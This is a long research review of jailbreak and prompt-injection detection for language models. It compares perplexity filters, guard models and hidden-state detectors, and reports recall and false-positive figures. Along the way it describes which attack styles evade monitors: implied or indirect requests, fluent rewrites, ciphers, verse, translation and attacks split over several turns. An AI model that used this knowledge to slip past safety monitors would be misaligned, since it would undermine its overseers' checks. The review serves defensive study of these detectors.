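The best TAP text succeeded 99.8% of the time despite the filter. Actor Critic's success rate unexpectedly fell from 96.8% on the undefended model to 65.4%, although its text is readable and the filter had caught none of it on Gemini 1.5. Shi and colleagues don't explain the drop. When they let each method search with the filter in place, Actor Critic's best result rose to 75%, but Beam Search's fell to 68% and TAP's to 62.4%. They suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without making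 the model much safer, since attacks developed without the defence still work.

The most effective defence in the same tests used a separate model to judge whether the action Gemini proposed plausibly followed from the user's request, without looking at the suspicious text. Sending an email is a strange response to a request for a summary, however normal the planted instructions sound. With this check in place, no attack succeeded more than 0.4% of the time, or 3% when the attacker adapted to it. The researchers point out that an attack may not stand out if it seeks the same kind of action as the user, such as forwarding emails.

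### The audit that found no flags

Pratap and colleagues ran the most direct test of perplexity filtering on fluent jailbreaks. They assembled 100 prompts, some their own and the rest from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit communities and Discord servers. The prompts rely on personas, hypothetical scenarios, paraphrase and similar framing. The researchers tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and applied a filter with ten-token windows at five thresholds. Before looking at the results, they recorded their prediction that the filter would detect almost none of the prompts at any threshold if its assumption failed.

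The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Those records come from only 100 prompts, each tested with six models and five thresholds. The evidence on detection is closer to 100 observations, because a prompt's perplexity under one reference model doesn't change with the model that later answers it, and a prompt below the lowest threshold is also below the other four. If the prompts were a random sample of such attacks, finding no flags would be consistent with a true recall of up to about 3%. With 3,000 independent prompts, the upper limit would be about 0.1%.

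It is also hard to tell how strict the filter was. Its thresholds run from 2 to 10 and apply to a "token ratio" that the audit doesn't define, so readers can't compare them with a perplexity limit such as 1,000. The researchers also didn't run an unreadable suffix through the same filter to confirm that it could flag one, so a fault in the filter's code could explain the row of zeros.

The success rates are also a problem. A filter that never fires can't change a model's answers, so the rates should be about the same with and without it.

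| Model | Jailbroken, no defence | Jailbroken, perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% |

Models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, which may account for the small changes. The drop from 24% to 11% on Phi-4 is larger than chance would usually produce with 100 prompts. In the audit, a token-ratio heuristic also "filtered" 803 records that had no signal above the threshold, and it is unclear what happened to them. If the heuristic blocked some prompts, that might explain Phi-4's lower rate, but it would also mean the filter was more active than the headline result suggests.

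Even attacks that got past the filter often failed. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts. With the filter in place, Granite and Phi-4 accounted for 315 of the 346 successes, and the other four models refused almost everything the filter missed.

Pratap and colleagues also call the detection boundary "inverted", meaning that attacks had lower perplexity than harmless text. Their audit doesn't support this, because it gives no perplexities for harmless traffic. No attacks were flagged, so they all stayed below the thresholds, but harmless prompts could have scored lower still. The narrower conclusion that a perplexity filter misses most fluent jailbreaks has better support. It agrees with the Gemini results and with those of Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, which missed all 23 human-written attacks in its test set.

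### Stated and implied aims

A guard model classifies text by its meaning, so it should do better than a perplexity filter on fluent attacks. Its advantage shrinks when the sender leaves the harmful aim unstated. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) isolated this effect with a benchmark of 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions. The blunt version states the harmful aim, the direct version names the action in neutral words, and the indirect version only implies it, sometimes through a hypothetical or fictional setting. Two language models checked that the request stayed the same across versions, and two people confirmed this on a sample.

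Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chatbot prompts, and kept it there for all three versions.

| Guard model | Indirect, flagged | Direct, flagged | Blunt, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

WildGuard generally ranked indirect requests above harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.96, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 54% of the indirect requests.

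The model behind the guard, Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered more requests as the wording became softer. Out of 647 requests, it answered 12 at least once in eight attempts when the wording was blunt, 71 when it was direct and 340 when it was indirect. Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. The best guard let 153 of these through and the worst let through 321. Guards and models seem to fail on the same requests, so the guard is weakest on the requests that the model would answer. Combining guards helped little for the same reason.

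Karne tested whether the softer requests were simply milder ones that the model was right to answer. Two automated graders graded the answers against the original requests and agreed that the model had given at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344.

The guards appear to treat bluntness as a sign of harm. Karne measured how Qwen3Guard's internal activity changes from indirect to blunt versions of harmless requests, then added that change to the guard's activity while it read indirect harmful requests. Among the harmful requests that Gemma would answer, the share the guard flagged rose from 26% to 96%, although the text hadn't changed. This is one experiment on one guard, but it is consistent with the flag rates.

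Karne also tried to remove this behavior from Qwen3Guard by retraining it. On held-out indirect requests that Gemma answers, the original guard had a recall of 24%. Training on harmful requests in all three versions raised this to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because the training examples with indirect wording were all harmful. Adding harmless requests in all three versions reduced the false alarms to 1.1% and left recall at 89%. Recall on requests with a persuasive frame, from a separate benchmark, rose from 8% to only 36%. The retrained guard also flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain a violent word, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program, compared with 0.4% for the original guard.

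Karne did not measure perplexity, so the benchmark can't directly show how a token-based filter would respond to the three versions. There is little reason to expect such a filter to flag the indirect ones, since people often use hypotheticals and polite, roundabout phrasing.

People can often recognise an implied aim. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) makes a similar comparison for robot instructions, with 51 at each level of explicitness. Human annotators identified the harmful intent in 82% of the instructions that only implied it. Yet at the two less explicit levels, the robot completed the task and the monitor raised no flag in 66% to 97% of harmful runs, depending on the monitor. The annotators found the intent by understanding the instructions, and nothing suggests that they found the wording odd.

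"Implicit" has a different meaning in *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2025), a benchmark of harmless-looking questions to which a model may give false and dangerous answers. They passed a language-model filter more easily than typical jailbreaks did. But a person with no bad purpose might ask one of them, and then the harm comes from the model's mistake, with no adversarial intent to detect. Adding these questions to a test of attack detection would lower measured recall without showing that the detector had missed an attacker.

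### Judging what a text is for

Fluent manipulation can be easy to detect when the defender knows the attacker's goal. *SCI-Defense* studies sellers who add text to a product listing to make a language model rank it first. The text is polite, grammatical and free of harmful content. A windowed perplexity filter caught only 3 to 5% of these attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.3%.

The SCI-Defense system relies mainly on a language model that scores each listing for five persuasive devices, such as false urgency and disparagement of named competitors. With this model, the system caught 89.6% of attacks written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as customer reviews. Its false-positive rate was 1.2%, about the same as the perplexity filter's. A listing should describe a product, so an extended argument for ranking it first is suspicious even when its grammar is normal.

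The advantage depends on that expectation. In a test of the same system on web passages, with fewer examples, recall fell to 50% for reasoning attacks and 77% for review attacks. Expected input is even harder to define for a general chatbot, because its users have good reasons to write arguments, stories and instructions of every kind.

### Aims spread over several turns

When a user's purpose appears only in the whole conversation, scoring each message or judging its content separately will not reveal it. Pratap and colleagues therefore also tested a monitor that read the conversation so far after each of four turns. It scored each turn for harmfulness and kept the same kind of running sum that Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied to entropy.

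The audit included 6,000 conversations in which the attack was split over several turns, and 2,526 (42.1%) ended in a jailbreak. DeepSeek-r1 had refused every attack sent as a single message, but it was jailbroken in 75.7% of its split-attack conversations. The monitor flagged 306 of the successful attacks, a recall of 12.1%, and 523 of the other 3,474 conversations, which the audit reports as a false-positive rate of 15.1%. On these figures, the monitor did slightly worse than chance. About 37% of the conversations it flagged were jailbroken, compared with the 42% expected if it had flagged conversations at random.

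The audit's false-positive rate doesn't show that the monitor confuses attackers with ordinary users, however. The audit labels the 3,474 conversations clean but counts them as attempted attacks when it calculates the success rate. They appear to be failed attacks, and a monitor that flags a failed attack has judged the sender correctly. If all 6,000 conversations were attacks, then all 829 alarms were correct, recall was 13.8%, and the false-positive rate on harmless conversations is unknown.

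The researchers also designed part of this monitor themselves, adding a running sum because the published method they were testing doesn't specify how to add up evidence over turns. The method's developers had reported a success rate of 93% on another set of split attacks, but Pratap and colleagues think the separate steps of those attacks looked more suspicious. The monitor scored harmfulness with a keyword list in half of the conversations and with a language model in the other half, and the audit gives only the combined result. A keyword list has almost no chance of flagging polite messages, so the language model may have done better than 12%.

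Software agents face the same difficulty. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, built 2,653 tasks in which each step looks like legitimate computer work but the steps together cause harm. They showed guard models a growing part of each task description. The guards flagged fewer than 5% of the tasks after the first step and at most 27% after seeing every step. A detector for split attacks has to keep track of the earlier steps and recognize the harm they cause together.

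### Verse, ciphers and other languages

Some attacks would look odd to almost any reader without being garbled. The sender may put a request into verse, encode it with a cipher, or write it in a language that the developer's safety training barely covered. Perplexity is an unreliable guide to all three, even though a measure of oddness should be more likely to catch these attacks than any others except gibberish suffixes.

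*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) compares poems with prose versions of the same harmful requests to test whether verse makes models more compliant. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) suggests that verse could do this because it keeps the harmful aim but belongs to a style that is rare in safety training data. However, general training text includes a lot of poetry, so a scoring model trained on it may not rate verse as unusual.

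In a poem, inverted word order and unexpected images probably raise surprisal in places, while rhyme and stock phrases lower it. A poem made of real words should still score far below a perplexity of 1,000, the cutoff that worked best for adversarial suffixes in Alon and Kamfonas's data. This estimate is based on how perplexity is calculated, and a test on matched poems and prose would quickly settle it.

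Perplexity did not clearly separate encoded prompts from plain ones in Zychlinski and Kainan's test, even though a ciphered sentence contains hardly any recognisable words. Binary code shows how this can happen. In a long string of zeros and ones, the model soon assigns almost all the probability to those two characters. If each digit is one token, the average surprisal is at most about 1 bit, which is a perplexity of 2. If the tokeniser groups the digits in threes, there are eight possibilities, and the perplexity is still only about 8. Both values are lower than the perplexity of good prose, although a person can't read the string at a glance.

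Counting characters per token detects the encoding more reliably, but neither measure reveals what the user is asking for. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a guard that tries to decode the input before judging it. The guard stopped 94% of 18,790 attacks, which were created by applying ten kinds of jailbreak to 1,879 unsafe prompts. Its improvement over ordinary guards was especially large for disguised text. Once the guard has decoded the text, it can judge the request without having to treat the encoding as evidence of harm.

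A harmful request may not need to be disguised if it is written in another language. Shi and colleagues translated readable TAP attacks into German, Spanish, French and Chinese and tried them on an undefended Gemini 2.0. About 74% of the attacks became less successful, particularly those that had worked best in English. Some that had been weak in English became more successful, especially in Chinese. These languages are widely used, so the results may not apply to languages that are rare in a model's training data.

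Whether perplexity flags a translated attack depends heavily on the reference text. Boreiko and colleagues' filter, which scored word pairs against mostly English text, rejected most harmful requests in Finnish but almost none of the English originals. It was reacting only to the language, although the Finnish result would look like respectable recall in a table of attacks.

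## Measuring oddness in the model's internal representations

Before a language model computes token probabilities, each of its layers represents every token in the prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 3,072 numbers. A developer can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point, collect the points for many harmless prompts, and check whether a new prompt's point lies among them.

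Hidden states carry information about meaning because predicting what comes next requires it. Many detectors use the hidden state of the prompt's last token, since by then the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to reply. But hidden states also reflect the prompt's language, formatting and length, so the distance between two of them combines differences in all of these with differences in meaning.

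A prompt with ordinary wording can have an unusual hidden state if it combines things that rarely go together. Bedtime stories and questions about industrial chemistry are both common. A bedtime story that depends on the details of industrial chemistry may consist of common words in a probable order, but few harmless prompts would put a model in the same state.

### Distance from the usual combinations

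Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is. A developer computes the mean $\mu$ of a set of reference points and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The distance of a new point $z$ is then

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Suppose that there are only two coordinates, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean on a ruler, at about 2.8. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

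$$D^2(2,2)=\frac{4+4-2(0.9)(4)}{1-0.9^2}\approx 4.2,\qquad D^2(2,-2)=\frac{4+4+2(0.9)(4)}{1-0.9^2}=80$$

The distances are about 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2). If the reference points follow a bell curve, roughly one in eight lies farther out than (2, 2), and almost none lies farther out than (2, −2), even though neither coordinate of (2, −2) is unusual by itself.

When hidden states have thousands of coordinates, their covariance matrix has millions of entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand prompts. Developers therefore usually compress the hidden states to fewer dimensions first.

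### Distance during the reply

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, apply this distance while the model is answering. They fitted one mean and covariance to the hidden states of 8,000 harmless instructions and another to those of 10,000 malicious ones. For each token of the reply, the detector computes

$$r = D^2_{\text{harmless}} - D^2_{\text{malicious}}$$

It averages $r$ over eight layers and the last eight tokens, smooths the result, and compares this score with a limit chosen for each model. If the score stays above the limit for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the reply and asks the protected model whether the conversation so far is safe.

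The researchers tried 12 kinds of jailbreak on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. The average success rate was between 52% and 75% without the defence and between 2% and 10% with it. These figures don't measure recall, because some attacks fail even without the defence. For example, cipher attacks on Llama-2-7B worked 16% of the time without the defence and 10% with it, so the defence stopped only about six of every 16 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

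The complete system added one percentage point to the false-positive rate on a mix of everyday instructions and XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. Without the final judgement, the distance score added 18.4 points. Most of the precision therefore comes from the final judgement, in which a model reads the text. The distance score reacts strongly to alarming subject matter, triggering a judgement 0.47 times per XSTest question and 0.06 times per everyday instruction.

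TrajGuard also provides less evidence about odd inputs than its use of Mahalanobis distance suggests. Because it subtracts one distance from the other, a bizarre prompt that is equally far from both groups scores zero. At the end of the prompt, the jailbreaks often still overlapped with harmless text. Their scores rose as the model began to produce a harmful answer, which took more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to monitor replies, but it is also evidence that the prompts were not very unusual by this measure.

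### Neighbours at every layer

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MTK, a detector that uses only the prompt. MTK compares the prompt with a fixed bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, it sorts the whole bank by distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts. This average is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all harmless (ranks 1 to 10), and 45.5 if 40 harmful prompts come first, followed by ten harmless ones (ranks 41 to 50).

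A model with 32 layers gives 32 such numbers, which Zhang and colleagues call a trajectory. They expected harmless prompts to stay close to other harmless prompts at every layer. They expected a jailbreak to be close to harmful requests at some layers, then move towards harmless ones at others as the framing that overcomes the model's refusal takes effect.

An isolation forest, here made of 500 random decision trees, scores how unusual each trajectory is. Each tree splits the data at random values until the points are separated. An unusual point has few others near it, so it takes fewer splits to separate than a typical one. The researchers fitted the forest only to harmless trajectories and set the threshold so that 5% of harmless prompts score above it.

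They tested ten attacks on four models, including GCG, fluent rewrites and translation into Zulu. The average AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.95 across the models. In a separate test with GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B, recall was 95%, with a false-positive rate of 5% on ordinary prompts and 2% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts with alarming words. The OR-Bench rate is low partly because the harmless bank included 200 prompts from the same collection.

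All the attacks were built from AdvBench requests, and AdvBench also supplied part of the harmful bank, so a jailbreak could have been close to the request it came from. This probably didn't matter much, because AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 when the harmful bank came from a different collection, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for AdvBench alone. It is more worrying that the default bank of 800 prompts per class beat both smaller and larger banks on average, which may mean the settings suit these particular attacks.

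The forest is fitted without any jailbreaks, but the ranks depend on the bank of harmful requests. Without that bank, the ten nearest harmless prompts would always hold ranks 1 to 10, and every input would score 5.5 at every layer, however strange it was. MTK therefore measures whether a prompt is unusually close to known harmful requests, which is a narrower property than being unusual.

Attackers who know how a hidden-state detector works can often evade it. When Zhang and colleagues tested such informed attacks, recall fell to 28% or less for four earlier detectors and to between 76% and 85% for their own.

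### Unlike any known attack

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead measure how far a prompt is from known attacks, to notice when a new kind appears. They call each pairing of an attack method and a model a source. For each known source, they compress the hidden states to at most 32 dimensions and fit a mean and covariance.

A raw distance is hard to interpret, so they convert it into a conformal p-value. They set aside $n$ calibration prompts from the source and count how many are at least as far from its mean as the new prompt:

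$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration prompts at least as far away}}{n+1}$$

If 4 of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far away, $p$ is 5/100, or 0.05. As long as the new prompt and the calibration prompts come from the same source in the same way, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or lower is at most 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

One small p-value can easily be chance, so their main detector, Persist-3, monitors a stream of prompts. For each known source, it averages the negative logarithm of $p$ over the last ten prompts, then keeps the lowest of these averages. If the prompts really come from a source, the average for that source should be around 1, so the lowest average is high only when the recent prompts fit every known source badly. The detector raises an alarm when the lowest average is above a limit three times in a row. The researchers chose the limit using known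 attacks only. In their shorter tests it was 2.386, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.09.

They used 11 attack methods and four models, and left out one method at a time. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the left-out method halfway. Persist-3 detected 46% of these switches, and a version that adds up evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised an alarm in 1,835 streams that came from a single known source. New methods that resembled a known one were much harder to detect. Across the 11 methods, the correlation between detection and distance from the nearest known source was 0.98.

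These false-alarm figures don't apply to ordinary users, because every prompt in the streams was an attack. A request for a soup recipe is also unlike every known jailbreak, and a run of such requests would presumably set off the alarm. The method becomes useful once something else has identified the prompts as attacks.

Qian and colleagues also combined it with MTK in a replay of recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B. MTK alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally worked. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and the version with a longer memory reached 49.7%, assuming that a stricter review stops every prompt it receives. MTK's 39.7% is far below the 95% recall in its own evaluation, although the attacks were different. In streams made up only of known attacks, MTK flagged 62% of all prompts, successful or not, so it may have more trouble with the attacks that work, much as Karne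 found for guard models.

### Separating the goal from the framing

People can make the same request as a bare instruction, as part of a film script or as advice to a friend. If harmful requests often use a particular kind of framing, a detector might do better by examining the framing and ignoring what is requested. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, built a detector called FrameShield on this idea.

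They made 6,269 prompts by having GPT-4.1 put the same goal into different framings and different goals into the same framing. They then trained a small network that turns a model's hidden state into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal, and the framing vectors of prompts that share a framing. It also penalises overlap between the two vectors and requires the two together to preserve the original hidden state.

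FrameShield takes the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts and rescales them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which makes squared distance from the mean equal to squared Mahalanobis distance. It then drops the main directions, which account for 80% of the variation among harmless prompts, and scores each prompt by its squared distance from the mean in the remaining directions. A prompt scores high if its framing differs in ways that harmless framings seldom do. The threshold is the 95th percentile, which should flag 5% of harmless prompts.

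The detector's accuracy across eight models ranged from 58% to 82% when it used each model's final layer, and from 74% to 94% when it used the layer that best separated harmful from harmless examples. Recall and false-positive rates can be estimated from the published accuracy and F1 scores by assuming that half of the test prompts were attacks. By this estimate, the final-layer version caught about 68% of attacks on Llama-3-8B and flagged about 4% of harmless prompts. On Llama-2-7B, it caught nearly all of the attacks but flagged about 82% of harmless prompts, compared with the intended 5%. Choosing a better layer for Llama-2-7B reduced false positives to about 15%, but also reduced recall to 75%.

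The separation between framing and goal is also incomplete. On Llama-3-8B, differences in framing explain 22% of the variation in the framing vectors, and differences in goal explain 18%. Farzam and colleagues allow some overlap on purpose, since some goals and framings don't make a coherent prompt together. But a prompt's framing vector may then be unusual partly because its topic is unusual.

### Detectors that have seen attacks

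A detector can test whether oddness itself is informative only if it was fitted to harmless text alone. If it was also fitted to attacks, a high score may mean only that the input resembles those attacks. None of the hidden-state detectors described so far fully meets this condition. TrajGuard uses a model of malicious instructions, and MTK uses a bank of them. FrameShield fits its final score to harmless prompts, but its network was also trained on harmful ones, and the better version used them to choose a layer as well. A perplexity filter is a cleaner test because its scoring model is trained on general text, not labelled attacks.

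*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares such a filter with a detector that uses many examples of attacks. The detector stores the hidden states of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples. For a new input, it finds the 3 to 11 most similar examples at each layer, calculates the share that are malicious, and averages the shares over a range of layers. If 4 of the 5 most similar examples are malicious at one layer and 2 of 5 at another, the average is 0.6.

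The researchers set the thresholds for SALLIE and the perplexity filter to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation examples. They also asked GPT-4.1 Mini to judge each input directly. The table shows the results for text inputs from a separate test set.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Prompt injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 33% | 33% |
| SALLIE with SmolVLM2 | 70% | 24% | 0.2% |
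| SALLIE with Gemma-3 | 80% | 75% | 6% |
| SALLIE with Phi-3.5 | 61% | 68% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini as judge | 93% | 99% | 0% |

Here the perplexity filter flagged harmless texts far more often than jailbreaks, and exactly as often as injections. Many of the harmless texts were counterparts of the injected ones, so the filter was probably reacting to material they shared. Its false-positive rate was 33%, against a target of 0.1%, which shows that a threshold can carry over very badly to new text.

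SALLIE's lead could come from the hidden states, which describe the input more richly than perplexity does, from its 20,000 labelled examples of what to look for, or both. Some of the test injections came from the same collection as training examples, though they were not the same items. To separate the two explanations, Azov and colleagues could score each input by its distance from the 45,000 harmless examples alone, leaving everything else unchanged. If that version performed as badly as perplexity, the labels would explain most of SALLIE's lead.

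Detection also depends on the choice of model. With Phi-3.5, SALLIE caught all 140 injections from one set of images, but with Gemma-3 it caught none. An input's position among hidden states depends on the model that produces them, just as its perplexity depends on the model that scores it.

### Intent, topic or dataset

Like a perplexity score, a hidden state doesn't depend on who sent the text, so a detector based on hidden states can't detect intent directly. At best it detects content that tends to accompany bad intent. It may also detect a difference in topic, or some accident of how researchers collected the harmful and harmless prompts.

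Nikolenko and colleagues ran into this problem with their measure of entropy partway through a model. They apply the model's last step to the hidden states of a middle layer, which gives a provisional prediction of the next token. They then track how the entropy of this prediction changes from one token to the next. The best-performing score on Llama and Qwen is the share of steps at which the entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts on that model.

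They compared three sets of harmful requests with two sets of ordinary harmless prompts. They then repeated the comparison with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste.

| Model | AUROC against ordinary harmless prompts | AUROC against harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
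| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

On all three models, the score tended to rank the lookalikes as more suspicious than the harmful requests. On Llama, the figure for StrongREJECT, one of the harmful sets, was 0.09, meaning that the harmless prompt was ranked as more suspicious in about nine pairs out of ten. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, one supposedly harmless prompt asks for an email that gets a user to supply login details. A few doubtful labels could lower a good detector's figure, but they wouldn't reverse the ranking.

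Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects a prompt's structure and not whether it is harmful. They call this result a diagnostic rather than a failure, because most harmless prompts in everyday use are routine. That is a reasonable description of average traffic, but the high AUROC is still little evidence that the score detects harm, let alone intent.

Their layer-by-layer results suggest an even simpler explanation. On Llama, the score already had an AUROC of 0.931 at layer 4 of 32, before the model has done much of its processing. At layer 0, the prompt's maximum entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.930. A maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens, so differences in prompt length could produce this result. The researchers leave comparisons with length and topic for future work.

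*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports the kind of control that would settle such questions. It studies linear probes, which multiply each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and add up the results. These probes are trained on labelled attacks, so they don't test for oddness, but the control works for any detector. The experiments use AgentDojo, a simulation in which software agents handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings while reading material that may contain planted instructions.

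In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other points in the same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, four describing position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. It did not use the model's hidden states, yet its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98, close to that of the probes. A probe could therefore pass this test without detecting injections.

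They then compared each attack with a clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the planted text, and with a lookalike, which kept the injection's formatting but replaced its request with a harmless notice. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the lookalikes across six open models. Much of the score therefore came from position and formatting, although the probes could still distinguish attacks from clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87.

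Adding twins and lookalikes to the training data lowered the false alarms to 17% and 11% and raised the AUROC to 0.98. The new probes still flagged 33% of harmless instructions meant for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. In applications absent from the training data, they flagged only 6% of the twins, but they caught 58% of attacks written as plain text, while the standard probes caught 95%.

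Testing TrajGuard on XSTest and MTK on OR-Bench controls for alarming vocabulary, but not for the length, style or source of the prompts. A proper test of oddness would fit a Mahalanobis distance to the hidden states of harmless prompts only, then compare each attack with a harmless prompt of the same length, topic and format. If the attacks still had larger distances, their hidden states would be unusual for a reason connected with the attack. If the difference disappeared, the detector would have been measuring how the researchers put their datasets together.

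## Harmless odd text, false alarms and the use of a flag

Researchers choose the harmless prompts when they test a filter, but a deployed filter has to score whatever people send. Much of that text is odd for ordinary reasons. A programmer pastes an error log, a student copies a formula from a PDF, or someone looking for a spare part types only its serial number. How much these messages matter depends on how many there are for each attack and on what the system does after flagging one.

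### Who writes harmless odd text

Short messages are a well-documented source of false alarms. Some of the highest perplexities in Alon and Kamfonas's data belonged to harmless fragments of a few words. Careless typing also raises scores, and a missing full stop was enough to do so in Wang and colleagues' test. A misspelling probably has a similar effect, because the tokeniser tends to break the word into rarer pieces.

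For code and languages other than English, the score depends heavily on the scoring model's training data. Boreiko and colleagues' filter rejected most harmful requests in Finnish but almost none of the English originals, so it would presumably reject harmless Finnish questions about as often. When a text mixes languages, each switch probably raises the score.

Web addresses often end in a random identifier. An 11-character code drawn from 64 symbols carries 66 bits that a model can't predict unless it has memorised the address. If the tokeniser splits the code into six tokens, they average 11 bits each, and the code's perplexity is 2^11, or 2,048, twice the best single limit in Alon and Kamfonas's test. Order numbers and cryptographic keys raise perplexity in the same way.

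Some evidence suggests that people writing in a second language can produce text that a language model finds more predictable, which would make a filter for unusual text less likely to flag it. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text, which often treat low perplexity, meaning predictable wording, as a sign of machine writing. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English exam essays by non-native speakers, apparently because the essays used a limited and predictable vocabulary. A hurried message with unusual grammar could still have high perplexity, so the effect of an attack filter may vary between writers.

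Users can also set off a filter with text they didn't write. Anthropic runs safety checks on everything its model Claude Fable 5 reads, including files and web search results, and warns in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that this material can trigger a block. Those checks look for harmful content, whereas a perplexity filter on the same material would have to score page menus, tracking codes and badly extracted tables.

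Perplexity varies widely even among ordinary items from the same kind of source. In an appendix, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* lists window perplexities for 21 items, drawn from emails and chatbot conversations, before and after an attack with BEAST, the method designed for fluency. Only 13 of the texts seem to be distinct. Before the attack, the average over each item's ten-token windows ranged from 22,000 to 260,000. A limit of 80,000 would have flagged 8 of the 21 items before the attack and 8 after it. A limit above every unattacked item would have caught only one attack.

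The highest window perplexity in each item was no more useful. It was exactly the same in 13 of the 21 items, at 1.25 million, which suggests that these items shared some strange wording, such as a template. BEAST raised the maximum in only two items, because the others already contained a window at least as odd as anything it added.

Detectors that use hidden states also wrongly flag harmless requests. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes with thresholds set on other data blocked most of the harmless requests that had been matched to harmful ones. Other classifiers in the study blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many harmful ones. A low false-positive rate on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as the attacks.

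### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, including 1,000 attacks. A detector with a recall of 90% catches 900 of them. If its false-positive rate is 10%, about the rate at which Jain and colleagues' filter flagged ordinary instructions, it also flags 99,900 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Only 900 of its 100,800 flags, less than 1%, are correct.

The general rule is that a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate:

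$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

The odds that an input is adversarial start at 1 to 999. A flag from the first detector multiplies them by 9, raising them to only 1 to 111. A flag from a detector with the same recall but a false-positive rate of 0.1% multiplies them by 900, so about 47% of its flags are correct.

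Both figures assume that the detector catches 90% of all attacks. Suppose instead that only 200 of the 1,000 attacks are odd and the other 800 are fluent prose that scores like harmless text. The detector then catches 180 of the odd attacks, but it flags the fluent ones only as often as it flags harmless prompts.

| Odd attacks, of 1,000 | False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
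|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 200 | 10% | 260 | 99,900 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 181 | 999 | 15% |

In the last row, the detector misses 82% of the attacks, and about 85% of its flags still fall on harmless prompts. It catches 80 more fluent attacks at the looser limit only by chance, since it flags fluent attacks at the same rate as everything else.

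The starting figure of one attack in a thousand is invented, and real estimates are hard to find. Developers publish how often their safeguards react, which differs from how often attacks occur. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic ran silently on live Claude traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. That number includes false alarms, omits every attack the system missed, and covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

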